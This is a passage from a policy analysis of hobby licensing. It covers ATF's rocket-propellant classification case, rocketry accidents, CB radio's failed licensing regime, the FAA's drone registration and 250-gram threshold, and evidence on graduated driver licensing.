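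ATF also argued that larger motors could carry a weapon a mile or more, and said its tests supported the 62.5-gram limit. Hobbyists could not check many of the results because they were classified. They pointed out that the rule restricted a single motor with 62.6 grams of propellant but let anyone buy a thousand motors with 62.5 grams each, or 137 pounds in all. Owners of antique guns could keep 50 pounds of black powder without a permit, although hobbyists considered it far more dangerous than rocket propellant. ATF correctly replied that Congress had created that exemption, but this did not answer the point about risk.

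The letter scale is also a convention, so the exact boundaries between levels are arbitrary. Doubling the impulse at each letter gives tidy steps, but the danger doesn't suddenly change at 640 newton-seconds. The order of the levels makes sense because a rocket with eight times the impulse can usually go higher and land harder.

Some launch-day rules do come from calculation. A rocket leaving its rail in a crosswind meets the air at an angle, and if the angle is too large the rocket may become unstable. NAR's 2013 briefing recommends a launch speed at least four times the wind speed. At four times, the angle is about 14 degrees (the arctangent of 1/4), which the briefing treats as acceptable. The briefing also shows 1,500 simulated flights of one I-powered rocket that reaches 2,580 feet. In winds of up to 20 miles per hour, some flights landed more than 2,580 feet away. A smaller parachute,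 or one that opened later, kept them all on the field. FAA rules require such a rocket to stay at least 1,500 feet from people and property not involved in the launch, so a flight can meet that distance at takeoff and still land among houses.

### The propellant case

Most high-power motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery solid fuel. The government listed it as an explosive in 1971, but for years this had little effect on hobbyists. In 1994 ATF told AeroTech, a motor maker, that only motors with 62.5 grams of propellant or less were exempt. NAR and Tripoli sued in 2000.

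The statute defined an explosive as something whose main or common purpose is "to function by explosion." ATF read this to include materials that deflagrate, or burn very fast without detonating as dynamite does. The clubs accepted that reading for the appeal but denied that their propellant deflagrates.

The dispute was about how fast the propellant burns. A chemistry text that ATF relied on put detonation above one kilometer per second, deflagration in the range of meters per second and ordinary burning in the range of millimeters per second. Another reference work in the record listed compounds of the propellant that burned at 3.81 to 101.6 millimeters per second. Even the fastest of these reached only about a tenth of one meter per second. ATF had never set a minimum speed for deflagration and said only that the reaction was "much faster" than ordinary burning.

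A federal appeals court rejected this explanation in February 2006. The judges asked in their opinion, published by FindLaw as *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, whether "much faster" meant a difference of ten, a hundred or a thousand millimeters per second. They accepted that an agency might need a flexible range with gray areas but required "some metric." An expert's statement that the propellant could deflagrate under pressure did not help ATF's case, partly because the agency had obtained it after the lawsuit began. The court sent the matter back to ATF and left the propellant on the list in the meantime.

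ATF reaffirmed its decision that October, this time giving a threshold burn speed. The clubs submitted evidence that the propellant could burn more slowly than the threshold. In March 2009 a trial judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009) that ATF had dismissed this evidence without explaining why it was unpersuasive. The judge's order removed the propellant's classification as an explosive. The judge noted that the clubs had waited nine years, and said that ending the classification posed no serious threat to public health or safety.

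In July ATF confirmed the result in its *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009). Buyers no longer needed a federal explosives permit for the propellant, though igniters and some black-powder products remained regulated.

The government lost because it could not connect its classification to measurements, even after a court had told it what was missing. Neither court found that the propellant was harmless or that it could not be an explosive. The 2009 order left ATF free to write a better rule or to ask Congress for one. The judge dismissed the clubs' remaining claims as moot, so no court settled whether 62.5 grams was a sensible limit.

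### Deaths, injuries and failed flights

The deadliest known hazard in the hobby has little to do with motor size. NAR's 2017 briefing lists five people electrocuted over the previous 15 years while trying to retrieve rockets from power lines, none of them at a NAR or Tripoli launch. The clubs' safety codes already forbid such attempts. A person can die this way trying to retrieve even a very small rocket, which requires no certificate to fly.

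In November 2015, a falling rocket killed Mike Bentley, a longtime Scout leader, at a Boy Scout rocketry weekend in Johnson Valley, California. He and another adult had launched their rockets together. According to a statement by NAR's president, reported in *Boy Scout leader killed by model rocket* (Maschek, 2015), Bentley was watching his own rocket when the other one arced over and struck him in the face. That rocket was about four feet long, with a cardboard body and a plastic nose, and nobody saw a parachute open.

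The president thought that both rockets had probably been within the weight and power limits for models. If so, neither flier needed a certificate. As far as NAR knew, neither belonged to a club. *November 14, First Anniversary of a Tragedy* (2016), by the rocketry club ROC, calls this the only death at an organized launch that the club could find in the hobby's history. ROC was flying about 25 miles away that weekend. It has since made its own practice stricter, angling rockets away from the crowd and suspending launches if rockets keep passing overhead.

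As of early 2017, NAR's briefing mentioned several recent injuries from high-power rockets but no deaths from being struck by one. Strikes on vehicles and buildings were "too common," and some fliers had suffered burns when motors or charges went off early. Burns have long been a concern in low-power rocketry too. *Model Rock Safety* (2022), a fact sheet from the insurance broker Alliant Insurance Services, cites a 1994 article in The Journal of Emergency Medicine whose title calls for stricter regulation of model rocket engines.

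Flight failures are much better documented. In 2005 NAR's safety committee reviewed 6,169 flights, most of them by model rockets, and found 523 failures, or 8.5 percent. About three quarters of the failures involved the recovery system, for example a parachute that never came out. Rockets with more than one motor failed about twice as often as simple ones. A club in northern Virginia later examined all 5,092 flights at its range from 2007 to 2009 and classed 374, about 7 percent, as unsafe.

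The Virginia club had the most trouble with multistage rockets and with motors from D to G, which mostly need no certificate. Certification may make the larger flights safer, but the smaller flights include many entries in a national student contest, so the difference may only be due to the fliers' experience.

Most failures hurt nobody, sometimes by luck. In one failed Level 3 certification flight shown in NAR's briefings, the rocket missed the crowd but fell back toward the launch area with more than 15,000 joules of energy, twice as much as another rocket that went through an SUV. Certification flights at this top level are among the more dangerous things a club does.

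None of this gives an injury rate for high-power rocketry, because nobody seems to have published the number of flights. The National Association of Rocketry says that hobbyists have made more than 500 million model rocket launches since 1957, but we can learn almost nothing about large motors from that figure. Few people fly high-power rockets. When ATF asked for comments in 2003, a hobbyist reported that 3,072 Tripoli members held certificates for motors above 62.5 grams.

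Suppose each of them made ten flights a year for 15 years, or about 460,000 flights in total, and no flight killed anyone. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of trials to get the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases. Here that rate is about one death per 150,000 flights. The true rate could be far lower, but 460,000 flights without a death would not be enough to prove it. Insurance claims would be a better source because they would also include broken windshields and minor injuries, but neither club appears to publish them.

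### Sellers, range officers and insurers

The seller is the first to check a flier. Level 1 lets a member buy H and I motors, and a dealer can ask for the membership card before selling one. The clubs also test motors, and fliers at a NAR launch may use only certified designs. Because few people can make a reliable large motor, the check at the shop is hard to avoid. Tripoli makes an official exception by letting members who have passed Level 2 fly homemade "research" motors, but NAR doesn't allow them at its launches.

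A volunteer called the range safety officer decides whether a rocket may fly. NAR's 2017 briefing tells the crew at check-in to confirm the flier's certification level, look up the motor on the approved list and inspect the fins, parachute and fittings. The crew also checks that the motor can lift the rocket quickly enough. The fire code requires thrust of at least three times the rocket's weight, and clubs usually want five times. For high-power rockets, the officer must hold a high-power certificate. The officer can stop a dangerous rocket before launch, whereas radio's volunteer monitors can only write to an operator after a breach.

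Insurance gives the clubs a reason to be strict. The National Association of Rocketry's *Insurance Questions/Claims* describes liability cover of up to $5 million per incident, excluding any activity that breaks the safety codes. The Tripoli Rocketry Association warns that the insurer may deny a claim after a violation, and that a local club can lose its launch site and its authorization over FAA violations. According to NAR's 2017 briefing, a club usually loses its launch site after a fire too.

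It is unclear how many fliers break the rules. The clubs can revoke a certificate for false statements, but neither seems to publish how often it does so. Fliers are less supervised away from the range. In a message reproduced on the competition website HeroX, NAR's president reported an incident with a high-power motor at a hotel where people attending a national launch were staying.

The best evidence of lawbreaking comes from letters that hobbyists wrote during the propellant dispute to ATF, the agency that enforced the law. According to ATF, a number of them described buying large motors and taking them across state lines without the federal permit then required. Many hobbyists plainly thought the permit pointless, and range officers didn't check for it as they did for a club certificate.

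ATF praised the clubs' self-regulation but said that voluntary procedures such as certification could not keep large motors from felons or terrorists, who had no reason to join a club. It did let a club with a federal permit supply motors to its members at launches and store the leftovers, so that each flier didn't need a separate permit.

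## What happened when licensing met a mass hobby?

In the United States, citizens band (CB) radio in the 1970s and recreational drones from 2015 had to absorb millions of newcomers within a few years, unlike amateur radio and high-power rocketry. The FCC licensed CB users individually and eventually gave up doing so. The FAA asked drone owners only to register, and it still doesn't know how many have registered.

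### A license without a test

The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945 for the public's business and personal messages. Affordable equipment was scarce, and by 1958 the agency had issued only 40,000 licenses. That year it opened a band where cheaper sets would work, which became CB. The fullest account of what followed is an audit by GAO, Congress's auditor, titled *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975).

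Unlike amateur radio operators, CB applicants took no test, and they did not have to show that they needed a radio. A five-year license cost $20 until early 1975, when the FCC cut the fee to $4. The government's printed copy of the rules cost $5.35, more than the reduced license fee.

From 1965, those rules banned much of what people wanted a CB radio for. Users could not chat for fun or discuss how well their sets were working. After five minutes of conversation they had to stay silent for another five. They also had to give their call signs at the beginning and end of each transmission.

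The number of licenses rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975. FCC commissioner James Quello (1976) wrote in *CB Radio* that about 600,000 applications were arriving each month and estimated that 12 million people were using CB legally. GAO had already found that examiners could spend only about two minutes on each application. At that pace, a month's applications would take 20,000 hours to examine, which is full-time work for about 125 people. In 1976 the FCC began letting applicants fill out their own temporary permits and transmit while they waited, which left very little of the original idea that an authority decides who may use a radio.

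About 20 million radios were in use, according to an Associated Press guide (AP, 1977). One license could cover several radios, so the gap between that figure and Quello's 12 million doesn't measure unlicensed use.

### Rules the FCC could not enforce

The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB in fiscal 1975, more than half of its radio interference complaints. Some came from neighbors whose televisions had stopped working properly. For less than $85, a CB user could buy an amplifier that raised a set's power to about ten times the legal limit.

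The congestion also drove away people the service was meant for. GAO surveyed business users whose licenses were about to expire, and 62 percent of those who answered said half or fewer of their calls got through on the first try. 80 percent listed hobby chatter among the reasons for not renewing.

To catch offenders, the FCC planned 13 traveling teams with direction-finding equipment but had money for only four. GAO auditors saw a team take as long as an hour to locate one person. The FCC judged each visit by comparing violations before and after it, but often made the second count on a Sunday evening, when people probably used their radios differently anyway. In Columbus, Ohio, a CB operator hit an FCC inspector and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

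Nobody had a reliable count of unlicensed CB users. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no license, while other estimates ranged from 50 to 80 percent of all violators. When inspectors checked trucks with CB sets, nearly 57 percent of the operators were unlicensed. Truckers were not typical CB users, though, since many used their radios to warn each other about police radar and had good reason to stay anonymous.

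The penalties made matters worse because the FCC could fine only license holders, so getting a license exposed a person to fines. A license holder who broke a rule faced a $100 fine, which the agency routinely cut to $25, while someone without a license usually got a warning letter for the same conduct. Over three fiscal years the FCC collected 1,377 fines, averaging about $77 each. It rarely asked the Justice Department to pursue people who refused to pay, because federal prosecutors didn't want such small cases.

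By February 1974, Justice Department lawyers had advised the attorney general that the CB rules were "virtually unenforceable," according to the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020). Radios were easy to buy, violations were hard to detect, and prosecutors and judges tended to regard the offenses as harmless.

### From license to license by rule

The FCC began by dropping rules that people ignored. In August 1975 it took chitchat off the list of forbidden uses and shortened the required silence from five minutes to one. It had also banned the sale of amplifiers that worked on CB frequencies, which put pressure on a limited number of sellers rather than on millions of users.

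Another proposal would have required every new set to identify itself automatically when it transmitted. The FCC's chairman expected that most radios in use would not have the feature for six to eight years, and warned that some owners would disable it. The agency never imposed the requirement on CB.

The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* let the FCC authorize CB without individual licenses, and in 1983 the agency replaced them with a license by rule. Congress also amended the law on fines so that the FCC could still penalize CB users without first sending them a warning. The FCC's *47 C.F.R. Subpart D*, a later version of the CB rules, describes the service as one for "personal or business activities of the general public," which includes the chatter that had once earned fines.

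It is hard to say whether conduct improved, because the craze had faded by 1983 and the channels were probably quieter for that reason alone. Some of the old trouble continued. In 2000, *Public Law 106-521* let state and local governments enforce some rules on CB equipment. When the FCC (2010) proposed to rewrite its personal radio rules, ARRL complained that unlicensed people with modified CB sets were still transmitting on amateur frequencies.

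The FCC can still act against individuals. In May 2013 an agent traced a continuous signal on CB channel 19 to a house in Enid, Oklahoma, and in March 2014 the agency proposed a $12,000 fine, according to ARRL's *Radio Amateur Facing Substantial Fine for CB Violation* (2014). The operator, like the man fined over the Idaho wildfire, held an Amateur Extra license.

### How drones got a 250-gram line

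In fall 2015 the FAA expected a holiday rush of drone sales and had no way of knowing who the new fliers would be. It decided to require registration and asked a task force which drones were too small to need it. The task force's 25 organizations included drone makers, retailers, pilots' groups and a model aircraft association, and they met for three days in November. FAA's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out their calculation.

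They started from an estimate, which came from British defense research, that an object carrying 80 joules has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. They then asked how heavy a falling drone must be to carry that much energy. A falling object stops speeding up when air resistance equals its weight:

mg = ½ρSCV²,

where m is the mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area facing the airflow, C is the drag coefficient and V is the speed. The task force assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimeters, so S is 0.02 m², and set C at 0.3. The energy on impact is ½mV². Combining the two equations and solving for mass gives

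m = √(80 × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 / 9.81) ≈ 0.245 kg,

which the task force rounded to 250 grams. Such a drone would land at about 25 meters per second, or 57 miles per hour.

The next step was to estimate how often a drone of this weight would kill someone on the ground.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Area of the drone | 0.02 m² |
| People per square meter (10,000 per square mile) | 0.0039 |
| Share of people outdoors and exposed | 0.2 |
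| Chance that a hit is fatal | 0.3 |
| Average flight hours between failures | 100 |

Multiplying the first four numbers and dividing by the fifth gives about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, or less than one death in 20 million hours. The task force judged this acceptable.

The arithmetic is correct, but several inputs could easily have been different. A drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a streamlined car better than a tumbling drone with four arms. With a coefficient of 1, the same method gives a threshold of about 450 grams. The second calculation also treats people as points on the ground. Allowing for the size of a head would raise the estimated death rate several times over.

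*Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2017) pointed out that the 250-gram line depends on the decision to accept a 30 percent chance of death from a blow to the head. The death rate doesn't explain the line. Even if a drone of that size were certain to kill anyone it hit, the formula would give about one death in 6.4 million flight hours, some 300 times lower than the rate the task force quoted for private and other noncommercial flying. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than that kind of flying.

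Members disagreed about the result. Some thought a 250-gram threshold would cover toys and discredit the scheme, while others wanted no exemption at all. They did agree that the FAA should not reuse the number for flight restrictions unless safety required it. Canada, Britain and the European Union adopted 250-gram thresholds anyway, and the Chinese maker DJI released a 249-gram camera drone in 2019. The FAA estimates from import records that Americans had about 885,000 drones below the threshold in 2025, down from 1.4 million in 2023.

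### Registration, a court case and a test

The FAA (2015) issued its drone registration rule on December 16, and the website opened five days later. A hobbyist gives a name and contact details, pays $5 and marks one number on every drone they own. The task force had wanted registration to be free.

The registration rule conflicted with a 2012 statute that barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. A hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down registration for recreational fliers on that ground, without deciding whether registration improved safety. Congress restored the rule that December in a defense bill. In 2018 it repealed the 2012 restriction and required recreational fliers to pass a safety test.

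The test, known as TRUST, opened in 2021. It is free and online, and fliers can correct wrong answers until they pass. The early counts below come from the independent review described in the next part and from the drone news site DroneXL (2022), and the latest from the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

| Date | Recreational registrations | Test certificates |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 1.1 million | Test not yet open |
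| March 2022 | 529,820 | 220,891 |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 1,226,168 |

In March 2022 at least 58 percent of registered fliers had no certificate, though some of them had probably stopped flying. There are now more than three certificates for each registration, but this doesn't prove that most fliers have passed, because certificates never expire and registrations lapse after three years. Owners of drones below 250 grams also have to take the test but don't have to register.

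Renewal seems to be a weak point. DroneXL's *Number of drone registrations with FAA plummets* (2021) reports that recreational registrations fell 60 percent early that year. Many of the registrations that Congress had revived in December 2017 had just reached the end of their three-year terms, so the fall most likely came from owners letting them lapse. The decline has continued more slowly. In 2025 the FAA gained about 4,800 new recreational registrants a month and lost about 7,700.

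### How many owners comply?

Congress ordered an independent review of drone registration, which the National Academy of Public Administration finished in 2020 and the FAA included in its *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The reviewers found that the FAA did not formally track compliance, so they had to estimate it.

FAA forecasters believed there were 40 percent more recreational drones than registrations, an excess of about 440,000. They attributed half of the excess to people who lawfully owned several drones under one registration, and between a quarter and half to people who had not registered. That gives 110,000 to 220,000 unregistered drones, or roughly 6 to 11 percent of the estimated total.

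The true figure in 2020 was probably higher. The forecasters relied partly on household surveys and assumed that every commercial owner had registered. But the FAA had predicted sales of more than 600,000 commercial drones in 2016 alone, and only about 400,000 were registered by February 2020.

Newer data don't settle the question. DroneXL (2026) calls the recreational registration count "almost certainly understated" as a measure of how many hobbyists there are. The FAA now surveys drone operators every year, but it draws their names from its own registries, so it misses anyone who never registered. Its estimates of the recreational fleet in 2025 range from 410,000 to 1.93 million drones.

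The FAA has issued few penalties to drone operators. The academy found that the agency completed 740 drone investigations of all kinds between October 2014 and December 2019. These led to 609 counseling sessions and 67 civil penalties. In 2018 the FAA recorded 2,428 drone events, most of them unconfirmed, and obtained information about the operator in 77. A witness usually cannot read the registration number on a passing drone, and the academy concluded that registration alone could not connect a drone in the air to its owner.

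### A license plate by radio

Remote ID, the FAA's answer to that problem, closely resembles the automatic identification that the FCC once considered for CB. Drones that need registration must broadcast their identity and location in flight. The FAA has fully enforced the rule since March 2024. Owners of older or homemade drones can attach a small transmitter or fly without one at an approved site. There were 2,655 approved sites at the end of 2025.

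The timing was better for drones than it had been for CB. By 1975 millions of CB radios were already in use, many from manufacturers that had gone out of business. Drones wear out in about three years on average, and a few large makers dominate the market, so new models with built-in transmitters can replace the old ones fairly quickly.

Remote ID broadcasts also help researchers learn how people fly drones, according to a study quoted by Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. But a Remote ID receiver can't count drones that don't transmit, so the data are better for studying compliant fliers than for finding the rest.

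The European Union grades its rules more finely. Its "open" category allows lower-risk flights without individual authorization. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it carries a camera and isn't a toy. Pilots of most drones above that weight must pass an online test, and those who fly a heavier drone close to people must pass a further exam. European regulators also used the 80-joule figure, but they applied it to the energy that a collision transfers to the head, and so used it to support a 900-gram threshold instead of a 250-gram one. A drone that weighs less than 900 grams, or that meets the energy limit, can qualify for a class with fairly light restrictions.

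### Why people kept some rules and ignored others

The price of a permit seems to have mattered little. Nobody the academy interviewed thought the $5 drone fee discouraged registration. What people had to give up to comply probably mattered more. Registering a drone takes a few minutes and leaves the owner free to fly it, while the CB rules prohibited the conversations people had bought their radios for.

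Many drone owners may not have known about registration. The academy found that few manufacturers mentioned it on the box and that online stores often didn't mention it either. Rocket fliers, by contrast, learn about certification when a dealer asks for their card. Most of the drone task force believed the FAA could not require a similar check at the point of sale, because its authority covered only flying.

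Rules that identified the user were especially easy to resent. Failure to give a call sign was the most common CB offense, accounting for about a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal 1974. Giving a call sign took no effort, but anyone breaking another rule had an obvious reason to use a nickname like "Mule Skinner" or "Bootlegger" instead. Radio amateurs give their call signs far more reliably, perhaps because they had to study for a license and don't want to lose it.

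Limits built into the equipment probably worked better. CB sets left the factory within the legal power limit, and owners had to buy an amplifier to exceed it. Amplifiers were cheap, yet excess power was not among the six most frequently cited CB violations. This may also be because power is hard to measure from a distance. Remote ID similarly lets the owner of a new drone broadcast its identity just by switching the drone on.

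The academy recommended that the FAA consider going further, with software that would keep a drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that they had registered and passed a test. Some makers already had the technology, but the FAA rejected the recommendation.

Rule-breakers in both hobbies were unlikely to be caught, even though investigators can trace a CB set's signal and a drone is visible in the air. The FCC and the FAA mostly gave warnings or advice to the people they did find. That may well be enough for someone who didn't know the rule, but it was less likely to deter the truckers, who kept their CB sets partly to avoid the police.

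## Do tests and graded privileges themselves reduce harm?

The records of radio and rocketry can't show whether licensing makes people safer, because neither hobby has a similar group doing the same things without a license or certificate. The best evidence comes from driving. Starting in 1996, American states made teenagers earn driving privileges in steps, a system called graduated driver licensing. States adopted it in different years and forms, so researchers can compare the states.

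### How graduated driver licensing works

A beginner first gets a learner's permit and may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. In the intermediate stage, the teenager may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. The last stage is a full license. Some states also require a clean record to move to the next stage.

Graduated driver licensing programs vary a good deal between states. *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2008) covers state programs up to 2005. About three quarters of them required new drivers to hold a permit for at least six months, and 89 percent limited night driving, but only about 40 percent limited drivers to one teenage passenger.

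New drivers need a lot of time driving alone to become safe, but that is also when they are in most danger, according to the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. The licensing stages are meant to address this problem. Drivers move up based on age, time and sometimes conduct, whereas amateur radio operators must pass a harder exam. The driving studies therefore provide more evidence about graded privileges than about graded tests.

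### What happened to crashes

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviews 34 studies of programs in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It was written for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. All the studies compared whole populations, either before and after a law or between places with and without one. The reviewers rank this among the weaker designs because many other things can change at the same time.

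Where they could, the reviewers subtracted the change in older drivers' crash rates to account for trends that affected all drivers. In one study, the crash rate of 16-year-olds fell 34 percent, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. The rate for drivers aged 25 and over fell 13 percent over the same period, so the reviewers credited the licensing program with the remaining 21 percentage points.

After this adjustment, the median fall at age 16 was 11 percent in the first year and 15.5 percent in later years in the review's detailed results, though its abstract gives 15.5 percent for the first year. The programs and studies differed too much for the reviewers to average the results or say which rules mattered most.

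A later analysis for the federal highway safety agency, *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), was more selective and kept only 14 of 49 relevant studies. Graduated programs were associated with 16 percent fewer crashes at age 16 and 11 percent fewer at 17, with no reliable change at 18 or 19. The result for 17-year-olds came only from the weaker studies.

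Stricter laws may prevent more fatal crashes. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30 percent lower under laws rated "good" than under laws rated "poor." But findings conflict on whether it is better to ban teenage passengers or allow one. McCartt and colleagues found a larger benefit from a total ban. Masten and colleagues found that limits allowing one passenger were associated with 20 percent fewer fatal crashes involving passengers at age 16, while total bans showed no reliable effect.

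Nobody seems to have randomly assigned teenagers to graduated or ordinary driver's licensing. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, found only observational studies. Still, a reduction in crashes of roughly 10 to 20 percent among 16-year-olds has been found in enough places that it is probably real.

### The rise at 18

In most states the graduated rules apply only to people under 18, so a teenager can avoid them by waiting. Masten, Foss and Marshall, writing in the Journal of the American Medical Association, compared fatal crashes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The table shows their results for programs that limited both night driving and passengers, from a summary published by the State of Connecticut (2011).

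| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change under stronger programs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 combined | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes, even a fairly small percentage rise among them adds many crashes. At these average rates, the programs would prevent about 7 fatal crash involvements per 100,000 people at age 16 and add between 5 and 6 at age 18. The combined effect for all four ages could be zero. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011), the dissertation behind the paper, estimated a net reduction of 544 involvements over 12 years.

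Masten told the public radio station KBIA that the rise might be due to "more novices on the road at 18." The share of California's 16-year-olds who got a license fell from 27 percent in 1986 to 14 percent in 2007. But California's graduated program began in 1998, so it can't explain any of the fall before then.

Two of the researchers then worked with a third to study individual drivers. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) used records of about 517,000 new drivers in California and 1.1 million in North Carolina to measure how long each went before a first crash. Under the graduated programs, people who started at 16, 17 and 18 crashed about equally often in their first year. Those who started at 18 had the most injury crashes that year, but they improved faster and had fewer crashes in the next two years.

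Their samples also offer some support for the idea that teenagers were waiting until 18 to start driving. After the programs began, the share of new drivers who started at that age rose from 11 to 15 percent in California and from 7 to 12 percent in North Carolina. But Foss and colleagues cite a national survey in which teenagers rarely named the graduated rules as a reason for delay, and they note that most follow-up studies found no increase in crashes at 18. Masten and colleagues found no reliable increase either, but they had so few results for older teenagers that they considered the question open.

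Extending the rules to older beginners might close the gap. New Jersey does this, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that people who started there at 18 to 20 had about the same first-year crash rate as those who started at 17, but many more crashes late at night. In Queensland, Australia, graduated rules cover beginners under 25. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) found fewer crashes after the state tightened its rules in 2007, but only a limited effect on deaths and serious injuries.

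### Less driving or better driving?

Graduated licensing could prevent crashes by keeping teenagers off the road, giving them supervised practice, making them study for a test, or threatening to withhold the license. The evidence is much stronger for keeping them off the road than for the other three.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found a way to separate the amount of driving from its quality, using crashes between two cars. Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and let θ be a teenager's chance of causing a crash divided by an adult's. If drivers encounter each other at random, then crashes between two teenagers, between a teenager and an adult, and between two adults should occur in the ratio

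N²θ : N(1 + θ) : 1.

Suppose there is one teenage driver for every ten adult drivers, and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash. For every 1,000 crashes between two adults, there would be 400 between a teenager and an adult and 30 between two teenagers. A law that halved teenage driving would reduce the 400 to 200 and the 30 to 7.5. A law that halved the risk each teenager posed would reduce them to 250 and 15. Comparing the numbers of each kind of crash can therefore help show whether a law reduced teenage driving or made teenage drivers safer.

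The researchers applied this method to police-reported crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005. They found that graduated licensing reduced crashes at ages 15 to 17 because teenagers drove less, mainly at night and on weekends, and not because they drove better. They saw signs that drivers might improve in the long run but considered this preliminary. One weakness is that teenagers don't encounter other drivers at random, since many teenagers leave the same school parking lot at the same time.

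Masten and colleagues reached a similar result using a simpler method. Crashes fell per teenager, but not reliably per licensed teenager. This matters for a hobby because a rule that drove away a fifth of the participants might cut accidents by about a fifth without making anyone more careful, and it would also reduce whatever good the hobby does.

The evidence for supervised practice is weak. Masten and colleagues found no evidence that requiring a set number of supervised hours helped. There were fewer crashes under programs with a 12-month learner stage, but a longer stage also delays when teenagers first drive alone.

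No study here isolates what people learn from a written test. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no proof that formally trained drivers crash less. Some studies in that review linked driver education to more crashes, perhaps because the courses put more teenagers on the road.

Newer evidence is a little more encouraging. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 in Ohio, where applicants under 18 had to take training. The younger applicants did better on the license exams and crashed less than people licensed at 18. But they were also subject to graduated rules, and the researchers did not know how many miles anyone drove.

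A randomized trial may help show whether driver training reduces crashes. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a plan to assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course. The researchers will then compare the groups' crashes in the first six months after the learners get their licenses.

Masten and colleagues found no evidence that clean-record requirements helped, but those requirements only delay a promotion. The threat of losing a full license might have more effect. Enforcement is also uneven. According to Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, some states don't let police stop a young driver just for breaking the night or passenger limits.

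### Licenses to work

Job licenses are closer to amateur radio licenses in that applicants often have to pass an exam. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* concludes that licensing may raise license holders' pay and reduce other people's access to work. It finds little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries.

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against many licensing rules, lists studies of particular jobs in its *Appendix C*. Some found no effect on dental health from regulating dentists, on deaths and malpractice suits from regulating nurse practitioners, or on test scores from certifying teachers. A study of real estate brokers that measured consumer complaints did find a benefit. The group's *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* acknowledges that research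 on quality and safety is sparse compared with research on economic effects.

The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners compared stricter rules with looser ones among professionally trained people, so they don't show that untrained people should be allowed to practice. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, describes some regulation of doctors as justified but notes that it has also served to limit their numbers. Hobbyists have no income to protect from newcomers, but a badly chosen test can still keep capable people out, as the Morse test did.

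### After the Morse test

Dropping the Morse test in 2007 gave researchers a chance to see whether a test improves conduct. Some amateurs had argued that it kept out bad operators and was the only part of the exam that people couldn't just memorize. If they were right, violations should have increased after 2007, but nobody seems to have published comparable counts from before and after.

The FCC's *Report and Order and Order on Reconsideration* (2006), written after more than 3,900 comments and replies, described the record as "devoid of a demonstrated nexus" between Morse skill and conduct on the air. The FCC credited education and self-policing, rather than the test, with removing bad operators. The test may still have had an effect that the record didn't show.

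News reports would be a poor substitute for proper counts of enforcement cases. According to ARRL's *Riley Hollingsworth to North Carolina Club*, Hollingsworth, the FCC's former head of amateur enforcement, said after he retired that people heard less about enforcement because the amateur press now covered only the "big announcements." A drop in reported cases after 2007 could therefore reflect less publicity rather than fewer cases.

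In 2005, while the Morse test still existed, Hollingsworth told a convention that his "problem children" were mostly Advanced and Extra license holders, not Technicians, according to *The FCC's Riley Hollingsworth*. All holders of the higher licenses had passed a Morse test, while many Technicians had not, which counts against the idea that the test screened out troublemakers. But the higher licenses also allow use of much more of the shortwave spectrum, so their holders have more chances to cause trouble.

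### Accident and malice

Tests and graded privileges are best suited to preventing accidents. A rocket flier can learn to check a parachute by preparing for a test, and a curfew can keep a new driver off the road at night. Both rely on the person not wanting to hurt anyone. That may be true of most rule-breakers in amateur radio, since Hollingsworth told the club that much of the interference people think is deliberate is accidental.

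Someone who intends harm can pass the test, or skip it and act without a license. The Idaho man whom the FCC fined for transmitting on a firefighting frequency held the highest class of license. Studying for a test might even make a malicious person more capable.

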